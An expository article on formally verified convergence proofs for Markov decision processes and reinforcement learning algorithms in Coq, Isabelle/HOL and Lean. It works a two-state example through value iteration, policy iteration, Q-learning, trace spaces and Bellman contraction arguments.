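# Formal convergence proofs for Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

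## Markov decision processes, learning algorithms and proof assistants

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step an agent observes the current state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Richard Bellman developed much of the theory in the 1950s, and people now use MDPs in medicine, finance, logistics and robotics. MDPs are also the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error.

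Much of the theory of Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning consists of convergence theorems. Each states that, under certain conditions, a particular algorithm's estimates approach the right answer the longer it runs. Since about 2020, a handful of researchers have rewritten these theorems and their proofs for Coq, Isabelle/HOL and Lean. These are proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only after checking every step. Understanding this work requires knowing the definitions, the algorithms and roughly what a proof assistant does.

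### States, policies and values

An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021), in *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, call the model memoryless, meaning that how the agent reached a state has no effect on what happens next. Some authors also let the reward depend on the next state $s'$. This does not change the expected reward, because averaging over the next states gives a reward that depends only on $s$ and $a$.

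A simple Markov decision process has two states, A and B. In A, the agent can "stay", which earns 1 and leaves it in A, or "go", which earns 0 and takes it to B with probability 0.8 or leaves it in A with probability 0.2. B has a single action, which earns 2 and leads back to B. The agent in A therefore chooses between a smaller reward now and a chance of larger rewards later.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2023) uses the most general version, in which the rule may depend on everything that has happened so far and may pick its action at random. "Stay ten times, then go" and "toss a coin at every step" are both policies in this sense. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step, and a deterministic one involves no randomness. The example has exactly two policies that are both stationary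 and deterministic: always stay and always go. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that in a finite MDP with discounting, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal among all policies, so comparing these two is enough to find an optimal policy for the example.

Discounting is there because undiscounted totals are useless over an infinite run. Staying in A forever earns 1 + 1 + 1 + …, living in B earns 2 + 2 + 2 + …, and both sums are infinite. A discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$ and makes the total finite whenever the rewards are bounded. (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz write λ for the same number.) The value function of a policy π is then the expected discounted total from each starting state:

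$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r(s_k,a_k)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

Its close relative, the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected total when the agent takes action $a$ first, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π from then on. The two are tied together by the Bellman equation, which splits the total into the first reward and everything after it:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

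For a deterministic policy, putting the policy's own action in place of $a$ gives $V^\pi(s)$ on the left. That is enough to solve the example by hand. Take γ = 0.9. In B the value $x$ satisfies $x = 2 + 0.9x$, so $x = 2/0.1 = 20$. Always staying in A gives $x = 1 + 0.9x$, so $x = 10$. Always going gives

$$x = 0 + 0.9\,(0.8\times 20 + 0.2x) = 14.4 + 0.18x,\qquad x = 14.4/0.82\approx 17.56$$

The optimal values are therefore 20 in B and about 17.56 in A. An agent that stays in A once before going would collect $1 + 0.9\times 17.56\approx 16.80$, which is less than it would collect by going at once.

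"Optimal" here means optimal for this particular γ. For general γ, going beats staying exactly when $1.8\gamma > 1$, or $\gamma > 5/9$. For smaller γ, the optimal policy is to stay in A for good. A proof that an algorithm finds the optimal policy does not establish which γ to choose.

### Planning with the model and learning without it

Dynamic programming computes values or policies when the transition probabilities and rewards are available in full. Its simplest method is value iteration. It starts from any guess $V_0$, often zero everywhere, and sweeps through the states again and again with the update

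$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_n(s')\Big]$$

In the example, the first sweep gives 1 in A and 2 in B, the second gives 1.9 and 3.8, and the third gives about 3.08 and 5.42. On the first two sweeps, "stay" gives the maximum in A because the estimates don't yet include enough of B's income. From the third sweep on, "go" gives the maximum. The right policy can therefore emerge well before the estimates approach the correct values of 17.56 and 20. In practice, one stops when a sweep changes no state's value by more than a chosen threshold.

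Policy iteration works on policies directly. It computes the value of the current policy exactly, which means solving a system of linear equations, and then switches every state to the action that looks best against those values:

$$\pi_{n+1}(s)\in\arg\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi_n}(s')\Big]$$

Suppose the starting policy is "always stay", which is worth 10 in A. Going once and then staying would be worth $0.9\,(0.8\times 20+0.2\times 10)=16.2$, so policy iteration switches to "go". The new policy is worth 17.56. Staying once before following it would be worth only 16.80, and no other switch helps, so policy iteration finishes after one improvement.

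In reinforcement learning proper, the transition probabilities are missing. The agent sees only what happens: it was in this state, took this action, received this reward and arrived there. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table $q$ of estimated action values and, after each observed step, corrects the one entry for the state and action just tried. When action $a$ in state $s$ has earned $r$ and led to $s'$, the right-hand side below replaces the old entry:

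$$q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;q(s,a)+\alpha_t\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')-q(s,a)\Big]$$

The number $\alpha_t$ is the step size. In the square brackets stands the difference between a fresh one-step estimate and the old entry. Temporal difference (TD) learning, from Richard Sutton's work of 1988, has the more modest aim of estimating the value of one fixed policy, and its rule is the same except that the maximum disappears:

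$$v(s)\;\leftarrow\;v(s)+\alpha_t\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')-v(s)\big]$$

When there are too many states for a table, linear TD replaces it with a weighted sum of features of the state and adjusts the weights.

The example also shows why learning rules are harder to reason about than value iteration, which sweeps over a known model and avoids the following difficulties. Even if the Q-learning table is already correct, with 17.56 for "go" in A, each attempt changes that entry. If the attempt succeeds, the fresh estimate is $0.9\times 20=18$, and the entry moves up by 0.44 times the step size. If it fails, the fresh estimate is $0.9\times 17.56\approx 15.80$, and the entry moves down by 1.76 times the step size. The two changes cancel on average, when weighted by their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but any single update moves the entry away from the correct value. The estimates settle only if the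 step sizes shrink, and if they shrink too fast, learning can stall short of the target. In addition, no run that has reached B ever returns to A, so a learner needs fresh starts in A to keep collecting data about it.

Authors disagree about which algorithms count as reinforcement learning. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), the first group to publish a checked convergence proof in this area, present value and policy iteration in *CertRL* as two canonical reinforcement learning algorithms, and many courses do start with them. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, objects that such results belong to dynamic programming because the algorithms involve no randomness. The objection seems right for judging proofs, since a theorem about value iteration assumes exact probabilities and does not cover an agent that has only samples. Vajjha and colleagues acknowledge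 that their setting is one of complete information and leave methods for an unknown MDP to future work.

### What a proof assistant checks

A mathematician using a proof assistant writes definitions, theorem statements and proofs in its formal language. A proof usually consists of fairly high-level instructions, such as "argue by induction" or "apply this earlier lemma", which the software expands into elementary inferences. A small component called the kernel implements the rules of the logic, and only the kernel can certify a theorem. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz describe how this works in Isabelle. The many convenient tools built around the kernel may contain bugs, but these can only produce faulty steps, which the kernel rejects with an error message. Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) and Lean divide the work between kernel and tools in the same way. A reader can therefore rely on a result without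 following thousands of lines of proof, but still needs to trust the kernel and the axioms and check that the formal statement means what it seems to mean.

Formal definitions leave less room for error than textbook ones. In Vajjha and colleagues' Coq library CertRL, a probability distribution is a list of outcomes with non-negative weights and a proof that the weights add up to 1. To define the action "go" from the example, a user would list B with weight 0.8 and A with weight 0.2, then prove that 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. If the 0.2 were mistyped as 0.3, the proof would be impossible and Coq would reject the distribution. An MDP is a larger object of the same kind, made up of finite, non-empty sets of states and actions, a distribution for every state and action, and a reward function.

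Once someone has built such a package for a concrete problem, every theorem about MDPs in the library applies to that problem without further work. Vajjha and colleagues did this for a turtle in a five-by-five grid, proving that the definition holds when the turtle moves in its chosen direction with probability 3/4 and in the opposite direction with probability 1/4. Isabelle has a similar mechanism called locales. A locale fixes some constants and assumptions and contains theorems that depend on them, and anyone who proves the assumptions for a particular MDP obtains the theorems.

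The formal definition of an MDP has to be chosen carefully. *Markov chains and Markov decision processes in Isabelle/HOL*, by Hölzl, is the earliest of the Isabelle developments and focuses on questions such as how likely a system is to reach a given set of states. Chevallier and Fleuriot first tried to extend it, but gave up because it has no general reward function and its valid states are a subset of a possibly larger type, so every theorem needed extra assumptions to exclude the invalid ones. They wrote their own definition instead. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz wrote a third because they needed policies that choose actions at random, which Hölzl's version does not support. Isabelle therefore has three formal definitions of an MDP, and a theorem about one does not automatically transfer to the others.

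### Reasons for checking convergence

Vajjha and colleagues cite safety-critical systems as the motivation for CertRL; value iteration itself was not in doubt. Several research groups had developed ways of constraining a reinforcement learner, sometimes called shielding, in which a logical specification rules out dangerous actions and a formal proof shows that the constraint holds. Those proofs typically do not cover whether the learner converges. The learning algorithm is therefore part of the trusted computing base, the part of a system that everyone has to assume is correct. CertRL was intended to begin supplying the missing convergence proofs.

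A shield blocks dangerous actions whether or not the learner behind it converges, so the missing theorem would mainly add assurance that the constrained system also performs well. A convergence proof for a mathematical description of an algorithm also differs from a proof about the program that runs. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz made this point about earlier formal work, all of which, in their view, had dealt only with the abstract mathematics. They addressed the program as well, following the precedent of verified operating-system kernels and compilers.

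Published proofs also contain mistakes, which is another reason to formalize them. Zhang lists several from reinforcement learning theory. A peer-reviewed 2012 paper on actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and its values side by side, needed an erratum because one of its major results was entirely wrong. In a 2021 study of average-reward learning, Wan and colleagues pointed out that an earlier peer-reviewed work had given only a pseudoproof of their major result. The second edition of a well-established textbook repaired a major gap in the first. While formalizing proofs, Chevallier and Fleuriot found weaknesses in the pen-and-paper proof they were following, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz corrected a textbook proof about a variant of value iteration.

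These cases make a fair argument for checking proofs in this field, but a weaker one for checking these particular theorems. The errors Zhang lists are in work on algorithms more elaborate than tabular Q-learning, whose convergence he calls well known. Much of the value of a checked proof of a familiar theorem is that it provides infrastructure for proving unfamiliar ones. Zhang adds that reinforcement learning papers habitually skip the construction of a probability space for infinitely long runs and the technical conditions that every function on it must meet. He expects these omissions to be harmless when the MDP is finite, but sees a good chance that some results for infinite MDPs need extra assumptions.

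The relevant theory for algorithms that learn from samples is stochastic approximation, which studies how to approach a target through repeated small corrections based on noisy observations. In *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022) argue that any serious attempt to formalize learning with an unknown model must eventually deal with this theory's convergence proofs. They chose to formalize a theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky proved in 1956 because so many others follow from it, including convergence results for Q-learning. They did not derive the Q-learning results, and nobody formalized a convergence proof for Q-learning until Zhang, who used a different approach.

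### Main developments

- 2012 to 2017: Johannes Hölzl and Tobias Nipkow open the entry *Markov Models* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's public library. The *Journal of Automated Reasoning* puts Hölzl's account, *Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes in Isabelle/HOL*, online in December 2016 and prints it in volume 59 in 2017.
- September 2020: the CertRL preprint appears, with convergence of value and policy iteration in Coq. To its authors' knowledge it is the first formal proof of either. Vajjha and colleagues present it at the conference on Certified Programs and Proofs in January 2021.
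- December 2021: Chevallier and Fleuriot prove in Isabelle/HOL that an optimal policy exists, that value iteration comes within any chosen error ε of it in finite time, and that policy iteration finds it exactly.
- February 2022: Vajjha and colleagues release the Coq proof of Dvoretzky's theorem.
- June 2022 onward: Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verify executable solvers in Isabelle/HOL, publish them in the AAAI proceedings of 2023 and follow up with further work in 2025.
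- 2024: Mark Chevallier's doctoral thesis at Edinburgh adds an Isabelle/HOL proof of Dvoretzky's theorem.
- 2025: Zhang proves in Lean 4 that Q-learning and linear TD converge with probability 1 when the samples come from a Markov chain, and claims the first formal verification of both. The *Reinforcement Learning Journal* carries Zhang's paper in its 2026 volume, for a conference in Montréal that August.

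## Defining the value of a policy in a proof assistant

The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, and an expectation is formally defined only with respect to a probability distribution. A textbook can leave that distribution implicit, but people who formalize the theory have to define it, and they have done so in two ways.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz average over whole runs. The trace space $\mathcal{T}^\pi(s)$ is the probability space of infinite sequences of states and actions that a policy π produces from the starting state $s$. With it they define

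$$V^\pi(s)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mathcal{T}^\pi(s)}\Big[\sum_{k<N}\gamma^k\,r(s_k,a_k)\Big]$$

where ω is the run $(s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\dots$ Every expectation here is over a finite sum, and the infinite total comes in only through the limit. Vajjha and colleagues and Chevallier and Fleuriot don't average over runs at all. They compute the expected reward at each step separately and then add up the results:

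$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}_{(s_k,a_k)\sim D^\pi_k(s)}\big[r(s_k,a_k)\big]$$

where $D^\pi_k(s)$ is the distribution of the state and action at step $k$.

Take "always go" from state A in the running example, with γ = 0.9. A run spends some number of steps $j\ge 1$ in A and the rest in B. It has probability $0.8\times 0.2^{\,j-1}$, and its discounted total is $20\times 0.9^{\,j}$, because B is worth 20 on arrival and the agent arrives after $j$ steps. Averaging over runs gives

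$$\sum_{j\ge 1}0.8\times 0.2^{\,j-1}\times 20\times 0.9^{\,j}=\frac{14.4}{0.82}\approx 17.56$$

For the step-by-step version, note that the agent is still in A at step $k$ with probability $0.2^k$, so its expected reward at that step is $2(1-0.2^k)$. The series is then

$$\sum_{k\ge 0}0.9^k\times 2\,(1-0.2^k)=2\Big(10-\frac{1}{0.82}\Big)\approx 17.56$$

Both match the value found earlier from the Bellman equation.

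### Building the trace space

For finitely many outcomes, a list of weights is enough to define a distribution. Infinite runs are harder. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, every particular sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, so a list of weights would contain only zeros. What one can specify is how a run continues from any point. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz do this with a rule that extends a history, the alternating sequence of states and actions so far, by one entry:

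1. At the start, in state $s$, draw an action $a$ from the policy and record $(s,a)$.
2. After a history that ends in $(s,a)$, draw the next state $s'$ from the transition probabilities of $(s,a)$. Then draw an action $a'$ from the policy, which may look at the whole history as well as $s'$, and record $(s',a')$.

Under "always go", the history (A, go) leads to another (A, go) with probability 0.2, and to B and its only action with probability 0.8. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a probability for every finite run. For example, a run with two attempts in A followed by arrival in B has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

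The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends probabilities on finite runs to infinite runs. Suppose that for every length there is a rule for extending a sequence of that length by one random entry. Then exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences agrees with those rules on every event that depends only on the first $n$ entries, for every $n$. Hölzl had already proved the theorem in Isabelle and used it to build trace spaces for Markov chains, which are MDPs with no choice of action. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz apply it to the rule above.

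The resulting measure also assigns probabilities to events that depend on infinitely many steps of a run, such as "the agent never leaves A". If the agent never leaves A, it is still in A at every step $k$. Under "always go", the probability of this event is therefore at most $0.2^k$ for every $k$, so it is zero.

### Working one step at a time

CertRL represents distributions as finite lists. A finite list cannot contain every possible run of "always go", because the agent may need any number of attempts to leave A. At any single step, however, there are only finitely many possible states. The series definition uses only the distribution over states at each step, so Vajjha and colleagues do not need measures on infinite sequences.

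They build the distributions from two operations. "Ret" turns an outcome $x$ into the distribution that gives $x$ probability 1. "Bind" chains two random experiments, where the second depends on how the first came out. If $p$ is a distribution and $f$ assigns a further distribution to each outcome $a$ of $p$, then

$$(\text{bind}\;p\;f)(b)=\sum_a p(a)\,f(a)(b)$$

Chaining with "ret" changes nothing, and the order in which one groups the experiments in a longer chain doesn't affect the result. These properties make the structure a monad, called the finitary Giry monad after Michèle Giry's 1982 paper. "Finitary" refers to the finite lists. The general version replaces the sum with an integral, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz use it to write their rule for extending histories.

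Once the policy is fixed, each state $s$ has a distribution $T_\pi(s)$ over next states. Chaining $T_\pi$ with itself gives the distribution after two steps:

$$T^2_\pi(s)(s'')=\sum_{s'}T_\pi(s)(s')\,T_\pi(s')(s'')$$

This is the Chapman-Kolmogorov formula, a classical result about Markov processes. To get the probability of moving from $s$ to $s''$ in two steps, one adds up the probabilities of all the ways through an intermediate state. Under "go", $T_\pi$ sends A to A with probability 0.2 and to B with probability 0.8, and sends B to B with certainty. Two steps after starting in A, the agent is therefore

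- in A with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04;
- in B with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.96.

Its expected reward at that point is 0.96 × 2 = 1.92, so this term of the series adds 0.81 × 1.92 ≈ 1.56 to the value.

Chevallier and Fleuriot define value through what they call slices. A slice holds the states the agent could be in at a given step, and further functions supply their probabilities and the expected reward. Here the slice for step 2 contains A and B, with the same 0.04 and 0.96. For their later proofs they put the transition probabilities into a stochastic matrix, in which every row is a probability distribution, and multiply:

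$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.04&0.96\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row is the distribution from A.

The two groups disagree about matrices. Vajjha and colleagues avoid them because they would have to prove many tedious facts about stochastic matrices, whereas chaining with "bind" gives the Chapman-Kolmogorov formula directly. In *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control*, Vajjha (2022) argues more generally that proofs that stay close to the constructs of a proof assistant's logic are easier to formalize than proofs that follow traditional set theory, and gives the Giry monad as one of two examples.

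Chevallier and Fleuriot chose matrices because they want people in reinforcement learning to be able to use their library, and most of those people know matrices but not monads. Matrices also let them write the formula $V^\pi=(I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi$, which gives the value of every state at once from the transition matrix $T_\pi$ and the expected immediate rewards $r_\pi$. No matrix type in Isabelle's libraries had the properties they needed, so they adapted one from a library about differential equations, gave it a new norm and built a translation between two types of vector.

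Readability seems the better of their two arguments. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz combine the Giry monad with bounded linear functions and obtain the same inverse formula. Bounded linear functions serve the same purpose as matrices and also make sense for infinitely many states.

### Why the two definitions agree

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz argue that the average over runs is the better official definition because it is simpler and more natural. Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook, which both Isabelle projects follow, also uses this definition. They concede that it is difficult to work with because reasoning about the trace space is complex, so they prove that it equals the series and then use the series.

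On paper the argument is short. For a finite $N$, the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mathcal{T}^\pi(s)}\Big[\sum_{k<N}\gamma^k r(s_k,a_k)\Big]=\sum_{k<N}\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mathcal{T}^\pi(s)}\big[r(s_k,a_k)\big]$$

Each term on the right depends on only one entry of the run. In the Isabelle development, $D^\pi_k(s)$ is by definition the distribution of entry $k$ in the trace space, so it can replace the whole trace space in that term. If no reward exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the absolute value of term $k$ is at most $\gamma^k M$, so the sum converges as $N$ grows, by comparison with a geometric series.

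The formal version takes more work because sums and integrals may not exist. Before rearranging an expression, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz have to show that every function in it is measurable and integrable and that every infinite sum converges. They describe this as duplicate work that Isabelle's automation doesn't handle well, particularly when sums or integrals are nested.

They also prove a recursion for $D^\pi_k$ that does not involve infinite runs. It computes the distribution at step $k+1$ by drawing the first action and the next state, then taking the distribution at step $k$ from there. The policy for the remaining steps is π with the first state and action already in its memory. For a stationary policy the memory makes no difference, and the recursion becomes the repeated chaining in CertRL.

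Chevallier and Fleuriot checked their definition differently, by deriving the Bellman equation from it. This is a good test because the equation has only one solution for γ < 1. But it relies on the assumption that the Bellman equation describes the expected total, whereas the Isabelle equivalence proof starts from the runs. The Isabelle proof isn't a theorem in Coq, so it doesn't formally cover CertRL, but it is a good reason to accept the same formula there.

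The choice between a trace space and separate step distributions therefore matters little for defining values alone. The trace space is needed for questions about whole runs, such as the probability that a discounted total falls below 15, because the step distributions don't always determine the answer. Convergence with probability 1 is also a claim about whole runs, so Zhang's Lean proofs use a space of sample paths.

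### Encoding states and actions

Both definitions presuppose a formal MDP, whose form depends partly on the logic of the proof assistant. In Coq, a type can depend on a value, which lets Vajjha and colleagues give each state its own finite, non-empty type of actions. In the example, the type for A has two members and the type for B has one. A policy is a function that maps each state to a member of that state's type. Choosing "go" in B is a type error, so no theorem needs to assume that the policy picks only available actions.

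Isabelle/HOL has no dependent types, so Schäffeler and Abdulaziz use a single type of actions for the whole MDP and give each state a non-empty set of enabled actions. Functions in Isabelle are total, so the transition function has to assign some distribution even to "go" in B. The theorems therefore cover only policies that choose enabled actions. Schäffeler's *Theory MDP_reward*, the Isabelle source file for this model, allows countably many states and actions and assumes that rewards are bounded. Vajjha and colleagues can prove boundedness because their MDPs are finite.

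Chevallier and Fleuriot follow Hölzl in identifying an action with its distribution over next states, so "go" in A is the distribution with 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B. Suppose A had a further action, "rest", which also leaves the agent in A but earns 0.5. It would be the same distribution as "stay", so the reward function would have to assign both the same reward. This is more of a nuisance than a real limitation, because someone who only wants to maximize reward could drop the worse action beforehand. In his doctoral dissertation, also called *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler (2025) writes that labelling the actions avoids special handling of such cases and makes it easier to read in models whose actions have names. He acknowledges that Hölzl's unlabelled version can lead to shorter proofs and leaves a merger of the two to future work.

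Chevallier and Fleuriot's locale also permits γ = 1, where the total reward may be infinite. They define value as a limit, so a theorem about it is informative only if the limit exists. They prove that it exists if γ < 1, or if the agent is certain to be in a terminal state after some fixed number of steps. A terminal state gives zero reward, and the agent cannot leave it. "Always go" would not meet the second condition even if B gave zero reward, because at every step there is still some chance that the agent is in A.

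### Which policies the theorems compare

A policy is optimal relative to a class of policies if it does at least as well as every policy in that class, and the formal developments use different classes. Stationary policies depend only on the current state. Markovian policies may also depend on the number of steps taken, and history-dependent policies may depend on the whole past. "Stay ten times, then go" is Markovian but not stationary. "Toss a coin for the first action in A, then repeat that action for as long as you are in A" is history-dependent because it requires remembering the first action.

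Over a fixed number of steps, the best policy may have to change with time. Suppose the agent starts in A and collects only three rewards, with γ = 0.9. "Always stay" earns 2.71 and "always go" earns about 3.00 on average, but going first and, if that fails, staying for the last two steps earns about 3.08. In the finite-horizon theorem in CertRL, Vajjha and colleagues allow such policies by letting the agent use a different deterministic rule at each step.

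The infinite-horizon theorem in CertRL compares only deterministic stationary policies. Vajjha and colleagues say they follow the many presentations that state without proof that a stationary policy is optimal. Chevallier and Fleuriot also assume that all policies are stationary. They say they will prove that such policies suffice, but their theorem cannot show this because their set of policies contains no others. In the example, both results imply that "always go" is at least as good as "always stay", but neither rules out that an agent with a memory could average more than 17.56 from A. The textbooks do rule it out, but neither CertRL's Coq development nor Chevallier and Fleuriot's Isabelle development proves that step.

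To close this gap, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz first replace any history-dependent policy $\pi$ with a Markovian one. For a fixed starting state, let $D^\pi_k$ be the joint distribution of state and action at step $k$ under $\pi$. In state $x$ at step $k$, the new policy picks each action with its conditional probability under $D^\pi_k$ given $x$. If $\pi$ cannot reach $x$ at step $k$, the new policy may pick any enabled action. They prove in Isabelle that both policies give the same distribution of states and actions at every step.

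The coin-tossing policy shows how this works. At step $k$, the agent is in A and staying with probability 1/2, and in A and going with probability $\tfrac12\times 0.2^k$. The Markovian replacement therefore stays in A with probability

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+\tfrac12\times 0.2^k}=\frac{1}{1+0.2^k}$$

which is 1/2 at the start, then 5/6, then about 0.96. The two policies don't produce the same runs. The original never stays once and then goes, while the replacement does so with probability 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. Their values are nevertheless equal, at about 13.78, because the series formula depends only on the distribution at each step. The equivalence proof is what allows Schäffeler and Abdulaziz to draw this conclusion for a value they defined through runs.

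The construction also requires policies that can choose at random. Two histories may lead to the same state at the same step, and a policy with memory may choose a different action after each. A replacement policy that depends only on the state and the step number has to choose between those actions at random.

The remaining step, from Markovian policies to deterministic stationary ones, uses the Bellman optimality operator. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that if any policy is optimal, then some deterministic stationary policy is too, and that an optimal policy exists whenever each state has finitely many enabled actions. In the example, it follows that no policy has a value above 17.56 from A.

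The wider class matters especially for reinforcement learning. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns follows a history-dependent policy, because its next action depends on what it has observed so far. Unlike a theorem restricted to stationary policies, the Isabelle theorem covers such an agent and gives an upper bound on its expected reward while it learns.

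## The Bellman operators and the contraction proof

The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. Its right-hand side still makes sense when those values are only guesses, so it defines a map from one guess to another. For a guess $W$, write

$$Q_W(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')$$

for one step's reward plus the discounted guess at the next state. The Bellman operator $B_\pi$ of a deterministic stationary policy π uses the policy's own action in each state, and the Bellman optimality operator $B_*$ uses the best one:

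$$(B_\pi W)(s)=Q_W(s,\pi(s)),\qquad (B_* W)(s)=\max_a Q_W(s,a)$$

A fixed point of an operator is a function that the operator leaves unchanged. The Bellman equation means that $V^\pi$ is a fixed point of $B_\pi$. Value iteration applies $B_*$ repeatedly. The Coq and Isabelle convergence proofs rely on both operators preserving order and bringing any two value functions closer together.

### Order and distance

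Write $U\le W$ if $U(s)\le W(s)$ in every state. An operator is monotone if it preserves this relation. Suppose $U\le W$. Probabilities are never negative, so averaging over next states preserves the inequality, and so do multiplying by γ and adding the same reward. Hence $Q_U(s,a)\le Q_W(s,a)$ for every state and action. Choosing $a=\pi(s)$ shows that $B_\pi$ is monotone. For $B_*$, let $a$ be the best action in $s$ according to $U$. Then

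$$(B_*U)(s)=Q_U(s,a)\le Q_W(s,a)\le (B_*W)(s)$$

where the last step holds because the maximum is at least as large as the entry for $a$.

The distance between two guesses is their largest gap in any state, $d(U,W)=\max_s|U(s)-W(s)|$. For $B_\pi$, with $a=\pi(s)$,

$$\begin{aligned}|(B_\pi U)(s)-(B_\pi W)(s)|&=\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(U(s')-W(s')\big)\Big|\\&\le\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,|U(s')-W(s')|\\&\le\gamma\,d(U,W)\end{aligned}$$

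The rewards cancel in the first line. The second uses the triangle inequality, and the third holds because no gap exceeds $d(U,W)$ and the probabilities add up to 1. This bound holds in every state, so $d(B_\pi U,B_\pi W)\le\gamma\,d(U,W)$.

With $B_*$, the two guesses may favour different actions. Let $a$ again be the best action in $s$ according to $U$. Since $(B_*W)(s)\ge Q_W(s,a)$,

$$(B_*U)(s)-(B_*W)(s)\le Q_U(s,a)-Q_W(s,a)\le\gamma\,d(U,W)$$

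Exchanging $U$ and $W$ bounds the difference in the other direction. Both operators are therefore contractions with factor γ.

In the running example with γ = 0.9, the guesses (0, 0) and (10, 20) for (A, B) lie 20 apart. From (0, 0), the best action in A is "stay", and $B_*$ returns (1, 2). From (10, 20), "stay" would give 10 in A but "go" gives $0.9\,(0.8\times20+0.2\times10)=16.2$, so $B_*$ returns (16.2, 20). The results lie 18 apart, which is 0.9 times 20, and are in the same order as the guesses.

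The gap in A alone grew from 10 to 15.2, because only the largest gap is sure to shrink. The Euclidean distance also grew, from about 22.4 between the two guesses to about 23.6 between their images. Chevallier and Fleuriot therefore used the analysis library's type of bounded continuous functions, which already has the norm they needed, instead of Isabelle's standard vector type, which comes with the Euclidean norm.

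### Banach's fixed point theorem

Stefan Banach's theorem, from the 1920s, applies to any complete metric space. "Complete" means that whenever the terms of a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, the sequence has a limit in the space. If $F$ is a contraction with factor γ on a non-empty complete space, then $F$ has exactly one fixed point $x^*$, and repeated application of $F$ converges to it from any starting point $x_0$. After $n$ steps,

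$$d\big(F^n(x_0),x^*\big)\le\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,d\big(x_0,F(x_0)\big)$$

Each application of $F$ multiplies the distance between consecutive terms by at most $\gamma$, so step $n$ moves the sequence by at most $\gamma^n d(x_0,F(x_0))$. By the formula for a geometric series, the moves from step $n$ onward add up to at most the right-hand side above. The sequence is therefore Cauchy and has a limit. Since a contraction is continuous, this limit is a fixed point of $F$. If $x$ and $y$ are both fixed points, then $d(x,y)\le\gamma\,d(x,y)$, so $d(x,y)=0$ and the fixed point is unique.

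For value iteration from (0, 0), the first sweep moves the guess by 2, so the error bound after $n$ sweeps is $20\times0.9^n$. The guess for B is then $20\,(1-0.9^n)$, so its error equals the bound. It takes 73 sweeps to bring the bound below 0.01. Each further decimal place takes about 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 229 at γ = 0.99, so a contraction proof alone doesn't show that an algorithm is fast.

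Vajjha and colleagues reused a Coq proof of Banach's theorem that Sylvie Boldo and colleagues had published in 2017 as part of a project on the Lax-Milgram theorem, a tool for solving differential equations. They still had to prove that real-valued functions on a finite set form a complete space under the maximum norm, and that the Bellman operators are contractions on it.

### Metric coinduction and contraction coinduction

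Banach's theorem gives $B_*$ a unique fixed point, which I will not yet assume is the optimal value, so call it $\hat V$. Nothing so far connects $\hat V$ with what any policy earns. Making the connection means proving inequalities about a limit, which on paper usually involves choosing an ε and finding a step after which all errors are smaller. Vajjha and colleagues do it with a rule called metric coinduction instead. Let $F$ be a contraction on a complete metric space. A property φ holds at the fixed point of $F$ if

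- φ is closed;
- φ holds at some starting point $x_0$;
- whenever φ holds at a point $u$, it also holds at $F(u)$.

A property is closed if the limit of a convergent sequence has it whenever every term does. The rule then follows directly from Banach's theorem. By ordinary induction, φ holds at $F(x_0)$, $F(F(x_0))$ and so on. These points converge to the fixed point and φ is closed, so φ also holds at the fixed point.

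The closedness condition is essential. Starting from (0, 0) in the example, every sweep of value iteration gives B a value below 20, but B's value at the fixed point is exactly 20. The property "below 20" fails at the fixed point because it is not closed, unlike "at most 20".

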